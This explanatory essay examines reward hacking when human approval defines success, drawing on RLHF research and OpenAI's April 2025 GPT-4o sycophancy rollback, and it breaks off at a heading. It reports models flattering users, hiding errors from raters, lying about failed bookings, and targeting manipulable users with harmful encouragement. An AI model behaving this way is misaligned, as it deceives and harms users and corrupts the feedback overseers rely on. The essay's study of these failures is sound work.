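# Whether human approval can be hacked when approval itself defines success

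## Approval as evidence and approval as the standard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers use it where they cannot write a formula for a good output, such as a helpful answer or a readable summary. People compare or score outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Here, "raters" means the people who give these judgments, including users who press a thumbs-up button in a chat window. "Approval" means a favourable judgment from a rater, whether a score, a vote or a choice between two outputs.

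Training of this kind can go wrong through reward hacking, in which the model raises its measured score in a way that fails the score's purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items and never followed the course. It also mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and climb the rankings. The failure is easy to see in both cases because the race and the quality of the student body exist apart from the score.

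Whether a model can cheat to win approval depends on whether approval is a sign of some further quality or is itself what makes the output good. With ratings of taste, advice or value trade-offs, there may be no further quality. If a poem is meant only to please readers and they like it, it is hard to say how the model that wrote it could have cheated.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three steps, which *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as data collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. In the data collection, a rater typically sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. Developers then assume that each output has a hidden score r, and that the scores govern the choices through a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

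P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The positive number β sets how closely choices follow scores. With β = 1, two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that unlimited comparisons would determine the scores, except for a constant added to all of them. The proof assumes that raters choose as the formula predicts and that they see everything relevant.

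In reward modelling, developers train a second network, the reward model, to produce scores that match the raters' choices in the comparisons as closely as possible. It can then score outputs that no person has read. In the optimisation step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

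*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces several assumptions behind learning from human feedback through the history of economics and control engineering: that preferences exist, that numbers can capture them, and that a higher score means better behaviour. Engineers who minimise a machine's energy use have a clear notion of success. But human preferences drift with experience, and some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist at all as statements of what people value.

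*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: what the developers want, such as a correct answer; the judgment of human raters, who are often short of time; and the training score, which is normally a reward model's prediction of that judgment. The reward model can predict the raters' judgment incorrectly, and the raters can also be wrong about whether an answer is correct.

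### The definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues offer what they describe as the first formal definition. Take a policy, meaning a rule by which a system chooses its actions, and write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

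J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

That is, some change in behaviour is an improvement under one function and a deterioration under the other. In practice, one function is the proxy the system optimises and the other is the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 2. The proxy ranks the worse result higher, so the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse result higher. But over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable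 only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposes a looser test. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some ordinary reference policy, and it defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the reference policy did. In a traffic simulator, for instance, the reference policy is typical human driving. This test tolerates many small reversals that the stricter definition would catch, but it still needs a true reward for comparison.

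If approval is the true reward and training also measures approval, J₁ and J₂ are the same function. The definition then requires two policies such that J(π) is both smaller and larger than J(π′), which is impossible. Skalse and colleagues note briefly that equivalent rewards are always unhackable and set the case aside as uninteresting. But it is the case that matters for poems and advice, because it seems to imply that nothing a model does to win approval could count as hacking.

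Even when approval defines success, a model can still hack the reward model, because the reward model only predicts approval and can overrate some outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual pattern, called over-optimisation, in which the true objective first improves with the proxy as training goes on, then gets worse while the proxy keeps rising. If a model earned top scores for verse that every rater would throw away, even someone who thinks approval is all that makes a poem good could say it was hacking the reward model. It is harder to say what would count as hacking when the raters themselves sincerely approve.

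### A code fix, a poem and career advice

When a rater approves a repair to a computer program, the approval is evidence that the program will work on the inputs it receives. The evidence is stronger if the rater ran tests than if the rater only glanced at the code. In either case, whether the program works does not depend on the rater's approval.

A poem may be different. One critic might hold that rhythm and precise imagery make a poem good whether or not anyone notices. Another might hold that a poem written to please a reader succeeds when it pleases that reader, so there is no further fact about whether it was really good.

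Career advice mixes the two. Suppose a nurse asks whether to leave her job for a software course. The fees and the share of graduates who found work are facts. How she should weigh a steady income against the chance of more interesting work depends largely on what she values. A model could win her approval by overstating the share of graduates who found work, which would change her beliefs about where the advice will lead. It could also lead her to care more about prestige and less about security, which would change her preferences. Either could raise her rating of the advice by the same amount.

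Plato's *Euthyphro* contains the classic form of the distinction. Euthyphro defines the pious as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro accepts that the gods love it because it is pious. Socrates replies that Euthyphro has therefore described something that happens to pious things without explaining what makes them pious.

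Applied to raters instead of gods, the question separates two views. If approval is evidence, raters approve an output because it is good, and they can be mistaken. If approval is the standard, the output is good because raters approve it, perhaps under stated conditions. The formal definition of hackability does not distinguish these views. If raters never made mistakes, approval and quality would rank all outputs identically, so the pair would be unhackable on either view. The views differ when something changes approval without changing the output.

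### When the rater can be shown to be wrong

Wen and colleagues looked for such a shift in two tasks whose answers could be checked. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained models with RLHF, then had people judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which was which. For the reading task, they hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per item and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

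Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across set-ups, while correctness hardly changed. Among wrong outputs, the share that judges accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the judges' own tests.

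If these results hold, they are a plain case of reward hacking, because the questions had correct answers and approval moved away from them. Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF was the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can only learn to sound right.

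Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the hacking disappeared. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell to near chance but hacking still did not appear, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human studies, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, meant to resemble realistic supervision. The original study still shows that particular models, trained under poor conditions, misled careful people, but it provides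 little evidence about how often well-run RLHF does the same.

The two sides could take the dispute this far only because they could count correct answers. Nobody could rerun an experiment on poems and report that true quality had gone from 49% to 72%. Even in the reading task, the correct answer to each question was settled by three to five people reading without a time limit. The researchers used slow, careful judgment as the standard and found that hurried judgment fell short of it. One reply to the puzzle, discussed below, uses a similar idea.

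### Approval that rests on a false belief

Lang and colleagues give a general account of how a system can get more approval than its behaviour merits. In their model, the rater sees only part of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest, and bases the rating on the result they therefore expect. RLHF then favours whatever looks best to the rater, which may not be what is best.

For example, an assistant that installs software can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log the rater reads. A rater who finds no message about a certain package must guess whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, the rater scores the clean log higher than a log that showed the error, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

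The researchers call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if, compared with a policy that is best by the true reward, the rater overestimates its results by more on average and its results look better to the rater. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the system gives up some true reward to stop the rater from underestimating it, for example by flooding the user with logs to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each situation always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to the rater but is not best by the true reward must show at least one of the two faults when compared with a truly best policy that does not also look best.

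In the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, compares deceptive inflation to a child sweeping dirt under the furniture. He stresses that a system can meet the definition without intending to deceive or modelling the rater's mind. Trial and error is enough, because behaviour that makes raters overestimate the system's performance gets higher ratings, and training strengthens it.

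The theory assumes a single rater with a fixed reward function, so only the rater's beliefs can go wrong. It therefore covers influence on the rater's beliefs, but not systems that change what the rater wants.

### Gaming a reward and tampering with its source

Other work considers systems that can alter the source of their reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes gaming from tampering. A system games a reward function when it collects points that the function awards by mistake, as the circling boat did. It tampers when it inappropriately influences the process that produces the reward.

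Everitt and colleagues further divide tampering by what the system interferes with. It may corrupt the information that goes into the reward function, as when a car exploits a fault in its positioning receiver to appear to have arrived. Or it may change the reward function itself. When developers train that function from human feedback, the system can change it by influencing the people who give the feedback, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls "feedback tampering". Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect their users' emotional state to generate more likes. If that is true, and if the intended task is to serve useful content, they count it as tampering by present-day systems.

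Giving a human rater false information is roughly like corrupting the input, and changing what the rater values is roughly like rewriting the reward function. A toy world in the paper shows why rewriting is harder to judge. An agent pushes objects into a goal area, and its designers want a reward of +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. Certain tiles flip these values. The best plan for a standard reward-maximising agent is to set both values to +1 and collect everything. The agent then scores highly under the changed reward function, even though it collects rocks that its designers wanted to penalise.

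This counts as tampering because it violates conditions the designers had in mind, among them that the agent stay off those tiles. Everitt and colleagues state that a standard description of the environment is not enough to determine whether tampering has occurred. Someone must first specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which influences on it are not allowed. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of hacking. They find the line between tampering and gaming somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the description of the world recorded its effects.

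### Three replies to the puzzle

The puzzle assumed that measured approval and the true reward are the same. Each reply below rejects that assumption at a different point.

One reply is that approval is never the standard. On this view, poems and career choices have qualities that people can misjudge, even though nobody has written an answer key. Hacking is then a rise in approval without a matching rise in quality, as it was for the code fix. The view explains why readers argue about poems as if one of them could be wrong. But it is hard to apply, because a developer who accepts it still has nothing to measure except more approval. Its defenders must also explain what the quality is when informed people continue to disagree.

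Another reply keeps approval as the standard but changes whose approval counts, or when. The standard becomes the verdict a rater would reach with more information, more time or clearer thinking, rather than the one they reach after three tired minutes. Philosophers have developed this idea of idealised judgment into full-information theories of value. It restores two separate reward functions, with actual approval as the proxy and idealised approval as the true reward. Hacking is then a rise in actual approval without a corresponding rise in idealised approval. The untimed readers who wrote the answer key for Wen and colleagues are a modest, practical version of this idealised judge. The difficulty is choosing the conditions. More time and a true account of the facts are easy to defend, but each further condition, such as a trained ear or a liberal education, introduces a view of good judgment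 that needs support from something other than approval.

One can also accept actual approval as the standard but restrict how it may be obtained. A rating then counts only if the output earned it by an acceptable route, without deception, pressure or some other illegitimate influence. On this view, hacking is a fault in how the approval came about, and the output need not lack any hidden quality. The designers' conditions in the diamond world take the same form. The view can be made to fit the definition of Skalse and colleagues by setting the true reward equal to approval when the route was acceptable and to zero when it was not, so that true reward and approval again differ. But this formula doesn't settle which routes are acceptable. Somebody has to decide that, and accounts of manipulation differ.

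Everitt and colleagues discuss a design that borrows from the last two replies. The system works towards the reward function the user would have supplied if the system had followed a fixed, harmless policy never optimised for reward. They suggest this may be a good indication of what an unmanipulated user wants. The design avoids having to define ideal judgment, but it makes the verdict depend on which policy the developers call harmless.

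### One poem, three ways from 6 to 8

An invented example shows where the replies agree. A rater gives an unsigned poem 6 out of 10, and a rival poem has a 7. With these ratings as scores and β = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first poem a 27% chance of winning a comparison with its rival. If the first poem's rating then rises to 8 and the rival's stays at 7, that chance becomes 73%.

A rater's score for a model's poem could rise from 6 to 8 for three reasons. The model may have rewritten two weak stanzas and improved the poem. It may have left the text unchanged and falsely told the rater that a famous poet wrote it. Or the text may have stayed the same, with nobody telling the rater anything false, while the model changed the rater's taste over some weeks, so that lines that once seemed flat now seem restrained. A reward model trained only on the scores cannot distinguish these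 cases, because the scores are the same in all three.

| Why the rating rose | Approval is only evidence | The standard is approval under better conditions | Approval counts if produced acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poem improved | No hacking: quality rose | No hacking: an informed rater also gives 8 | No hacking: the poem earned the rating |
| A false claim about the author | Hacking: quality did not change | Hacking: an informed rater gives 6 | Hacking: the route was deception |
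| The rater's taste changed | Depends on which taste judges poems better | Depends on whether the old or the new taste sets the conditions | Depends on how the taste changed |

The false attribution counts as hacking on every reply. A simple test is to tell the rater the truth, which brings the rating back down to 6. The two extra points therefore depended on a false belief, which is the pattern Lang and colleagues formalised. Someone who thinks authorship is a legitimate part of a poem's value can accept this verdict too, since the famous poet did not write the poem.

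The change of taste passes that test, because the rater can learn everything about the poem and the model's influence and still sincerely give it an 8. If approval is only evidence, the new rating may be more accurate, because the rater has learned to hear the metre and the poem deserved an 8 all along. It may equally be that the model made the rater a worse judge of poetry. If the standard is judgment under better conditions, a fully informed rater would give the poem a 6 with the old taste and an 8 with the new one, and adding information does not determine which taste to use.

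The reply that judges a change in taste by how it came about is strongest here. It can distinguish a month of reading poems with a teacher who gives reasons from a month of using a feed that rewards every click on one kind of verse. But many real influences fall between these two, and people whose taste has changed often approve of the change. Their approval cannot settle whether the influence was acceptable, because the same influence may have produced the approval.

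## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Over the weekend, users complained that the chatbot kept giving them unearned praise, and on Monday 28 April the company began withdrawing the update completely. OpenAI called the fault sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than is warranted. The raters were ordinary people judging replies to their own questions, many of them personal.

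OpenAI first explained the update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Days later, on 2 May, the more technical *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### How thumbs became part of the reward

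OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of a user. Another added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

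OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the candid reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering reply wins whenever thumbs ratings carry more than a third of the weight.

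OpenAI described this as an early assessment. It didn't publish the real weights or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta studied a similar signal, the heart emoji, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, then trained chat models with different weights on that prediction and fixed weights on helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the model with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its helpfulness score, which came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons, fell by 16%.

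Users in that study often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the most heavily trained model began to produce goodbyes when nobody was leaving. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking. Yet the extra hearts came from real people, so the model had not merely exploited errors in the reward model. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so a rise of 28% meant roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Developers could infer little about what users thought of the messages without hearts.

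### The decision to release

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users in the test seemed to like the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from four employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

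OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees, however, told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and gave more weight to the users' favourable numbers than to the testers' doubts, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

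By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Four verdicts on one model

By then, four groups had judged the update or replies like those it gave.

| Who judged | What they judged | Their verdict |
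|---|---|---|
| Users pressing thumbs | One reply, moments after reading it | Sometimes favoured the more agreeable reply |
| Users in the A/B test | The new version in their own use | Liked it and, according to employees, returned more often |
| Expert testers | Many conversations, with the Model Spec in mind | Some found it slightly off |
| The public after release | Their own conversations and examples that others posted | The most vocal users hated it |

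If the update hacked anyone's approval, it was that of the users in the top two rows, because theirs were the ratings OpenAI acted on. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings went into the training reward, and the company used the A/B results to choose which candidate to release. Choosing the most popular of several candidates is a form of optimisation, even though no algorithm adjusts the model at that stage. The update did not please the expert testers or the people who complained online, but nobody had trained the model to please them.

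A sceptic could reply that two groups favoured the update, two opposed it, and OpenAI simply sided with the opponents. The complainers were self-selected too, and nobody polled the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. If the update was meant to please users, the A/B test suggests that it worked.

However, OpenAI had stated a different purpose before the complaints, in a Model Spec that discouraged sycophancy. Some of the flattery also included claims that could be wrong. When a user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Someone who asked in earnest and gave that answer a thumbs-up would have done so because of a mistaken belief about the café, and an accurate forecast could have reversed the rating. Calling that approval "hacked" therefore means more than preferring the judgment of other raters.

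Calling the approval hacked means less when the complaint is about tone. A user who enjoys warmth and exclamation marks is not mistaken about what the reply contains. If an expert tester finds the same reply cloying, the two differ in taste, and OpenAI is choosing which rater to follow, unless the warm tone harms the user in a way the rating doesn't reflect. OpenAI did not report how much of the extra approval came from false praise and how much from tone. It also did not report asking the A/B test users whether they still liked the replies once they knew about the sycophancy.

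Later work shows how much the choice of raters can matter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human comparisons. An AI grader scored how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Overall, the replies people preferred were only slightly more agreeable than those they rejected, but the groups differed when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. Among crowdworkers hired by the AI company Anthropic, the margin was 3.4 points. Annotators recruited in five countries for a project on diverse values chose the less agreeable reply slightly more often,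 by 2.3 points.

The collections also differ in their prompts and instructions, so these gaps do not reflect only differences between people. Still, the gaps are evidence against the idea that human raters generally reward flattery, and they are consistent with OpenAI's narrower claim that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

### An earlier experiment with gameable users

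Six months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs. They used simulated users, played by language models, in four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, a user described a temptation, such as drug use, and gave good ratings to replies that supported it.
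- In booking conversations, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error.
- In advice conversations, a user was undecided about a harmful act, and later rated the assistant well if they had gone through with it and enjoyed it.
- In political conversations, the user's question revealed an opinion that the assistant could echo.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. They trained it further with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies marked good or bad and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better than methods that need pairs of replies. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the replies with the most positive and most negative ratings. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

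Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant claimed to have bought tickets when it hadn't, or cast doubt on the trip so that the failure would not come up. Its lies about bookings influenced users' beliefs, like the hiding of error messages that Lang and colleagues analysed. In the advice setting, the model also changed what users chose to do.

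At first, every simulated user could be won over this way. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others who did not. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and gave them harmful encouragement, and the others appropriate advice. This won more approval than treating everyone alike, because the other 98% would have marked the harmful replies down. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way than users of a chat product, because the model usually has no information about the annotators, while the users who rate it have just described their lives to it.

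The researchers tried two kinds of remedy. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even at 75% of the total, this data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

The other remedy used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about tickets, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice.

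These results show what a model can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when some users reward harmful responses. They don't measure how many real users do so, because the researchers wrote the rules that determined the simulated users' ratings. The researchers describe the advice setting as unrealistic, but argue that the 2% result makes it less important whether the average simulated user is realistic.

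*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) studies what happens when a model cannot tell which users want validation. The researchers trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users and varied the share who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides whether they were at fault. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, the model judged about three to four more of every hundred posters whom the community had blamed to be not at fault.

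The model still distinguished blameless posters from blameworthy ones as well as before, but it became more likely to tell both groups that they were in the right. Asking for honesty made no measurable difference. Among blamed posters, the rate of being told they were right rose 11 points for those who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request. When users' wishes were stated during training, however, the model mostly targeted users seeking validation, as in the earlier experiment. The study's answer key was also a crowd's verdict, so the study strictly shows only that the model moved away from one set of raters' judgments while pleasing another set.

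The April update looks more like this general lowering of the bar than like targeting, which may be why OpenAI caught it so quickly. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, testers and most customers would have had little to complain about. Memory could make such targeting easier by giving a chatbot information about each user. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

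### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many users did not regard GPT-4o's warmth as a trick. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. The protests grew again, and TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) reported that a petition to restore the model had almost 21,000 signatures.

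*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the views of committed protesters and don't measure how common those views were.

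In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, written between August 2025 and March 2026, and used an AI model to classify them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 28% the lack of an equal alternative, and 29% users' rights. Someone could appeal to users' rights to object to how the company took the model away without thinking that GPT-4o gave good answers.

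None of this directly defends the April update, because OpenAI withdrew it after a few days. But the version it restored was also somewhat flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version dated from late March, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. People probably formed at least some of their attachment while using a flattering model.

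The protesters' approval was much better informed than a thumbs-up. They had used GPT-4o for months and could compare it with GPT-5, and OpenAI had publicly admitted the sycophancy. If good judgment mainly requires time and information, their view deserves more weight than the view of the A/B users, who had tried the update only briefly. Their approval also counts against the idea that people liked GPT-4o only because they hadn't noticed its flattery.

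Lasting attachment is also what one would expect if the model had changed what its users wanted. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On that view, the protest is part of the same problem. But people also protest when a good doctor leaves or a favourite café closes, so the attachment alone does not show that GPT-4o influenced them improperly.

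Evidence about users' lives would help more than further ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use could have harmed them, or people who were already struggling could have used it more. The journalists also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases show a serious risk to some users, but not that using GPT-4o made the people who campaigned for it worse off. We therefore can't tell from the protest whether their approval was sound or hacked.

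One of the remedies OpenAI planned in its first post was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but this may also reward flattery if a flattering model makes people fond of it. The April update increased users' daily returns in the A/B test, and Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. GPT-4o had stopped being the default almost six months earlier, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people had once preferred it. OpenAI (2026) also wrote that feedback from users who wanted the model back had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds.

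### What OpenAI changed in its launch process

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It promised to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, to check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model and give feedback before launch.

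OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers who found the April model slightly off could have outweighed the users who liked it. The rule puts the company's judgment above users' approval when the two conflict, so it depends on how well the company's staff judge what is good for users.

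Commercial pressure to satisfy users remained. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

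## Personal advice: what people rate highly and what happens afterwards

OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked the April update and came back to it. It could not show whether the chatbot's advice led them to quarrel with a sister, leave a job or send a message they regretted. Three later studies examined such consequences, or at least what people intended to do next.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

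In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, not just their stated opinions. A chatbot can flatter users this way even while contradicting them, for example by telling someone who says they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

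The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. An AI grader sorted the replies, and the researchers counted endorsements as a share of all replies that took a clear position. They used three sets of prompts:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often.
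- On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where a community decides who was at fault in a conflict, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers had chosen only posts where the community blamed the poster, so the human figure was 0% by design.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

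In the headline result, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to mean percentage points. The chart for the general requests shows each model's difference from the human rate of 39%. The average difference is 48, which puts the models at about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would put them at only 58%.

The technology site The Decoder reproduces a mild example in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

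Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, each participant imagined being a person in one of four disputes. Reddit users had blamed that person in each dispute, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the person's behaviour, wrote a message to the other party, and rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or challenged them over eight rounds. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

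| Effect of agreeable replies compared with critical ones, in points on a 7-point scale | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | Imagined dispute, human or AI label | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
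| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated it higher and were more inclined to use it again. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

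A warm, informal tone did not change how participants judged the conflict, so friendliness alone does not explain the effect. Participants rated replies higher when they believed a human had written them, but replies labeled as AI changed their view of the conflict just as much.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as support. A one-point gap could therefore arise because the agreeable chatbot raised people's confidence, because the critical one lowered it, or both. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check who later apologised. In the live chats, they heard only one side of each conflict. Some participants may have been in the right, and a chatbot that discouraged them from apologising may have given them good advice.

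### The choice of human baseline

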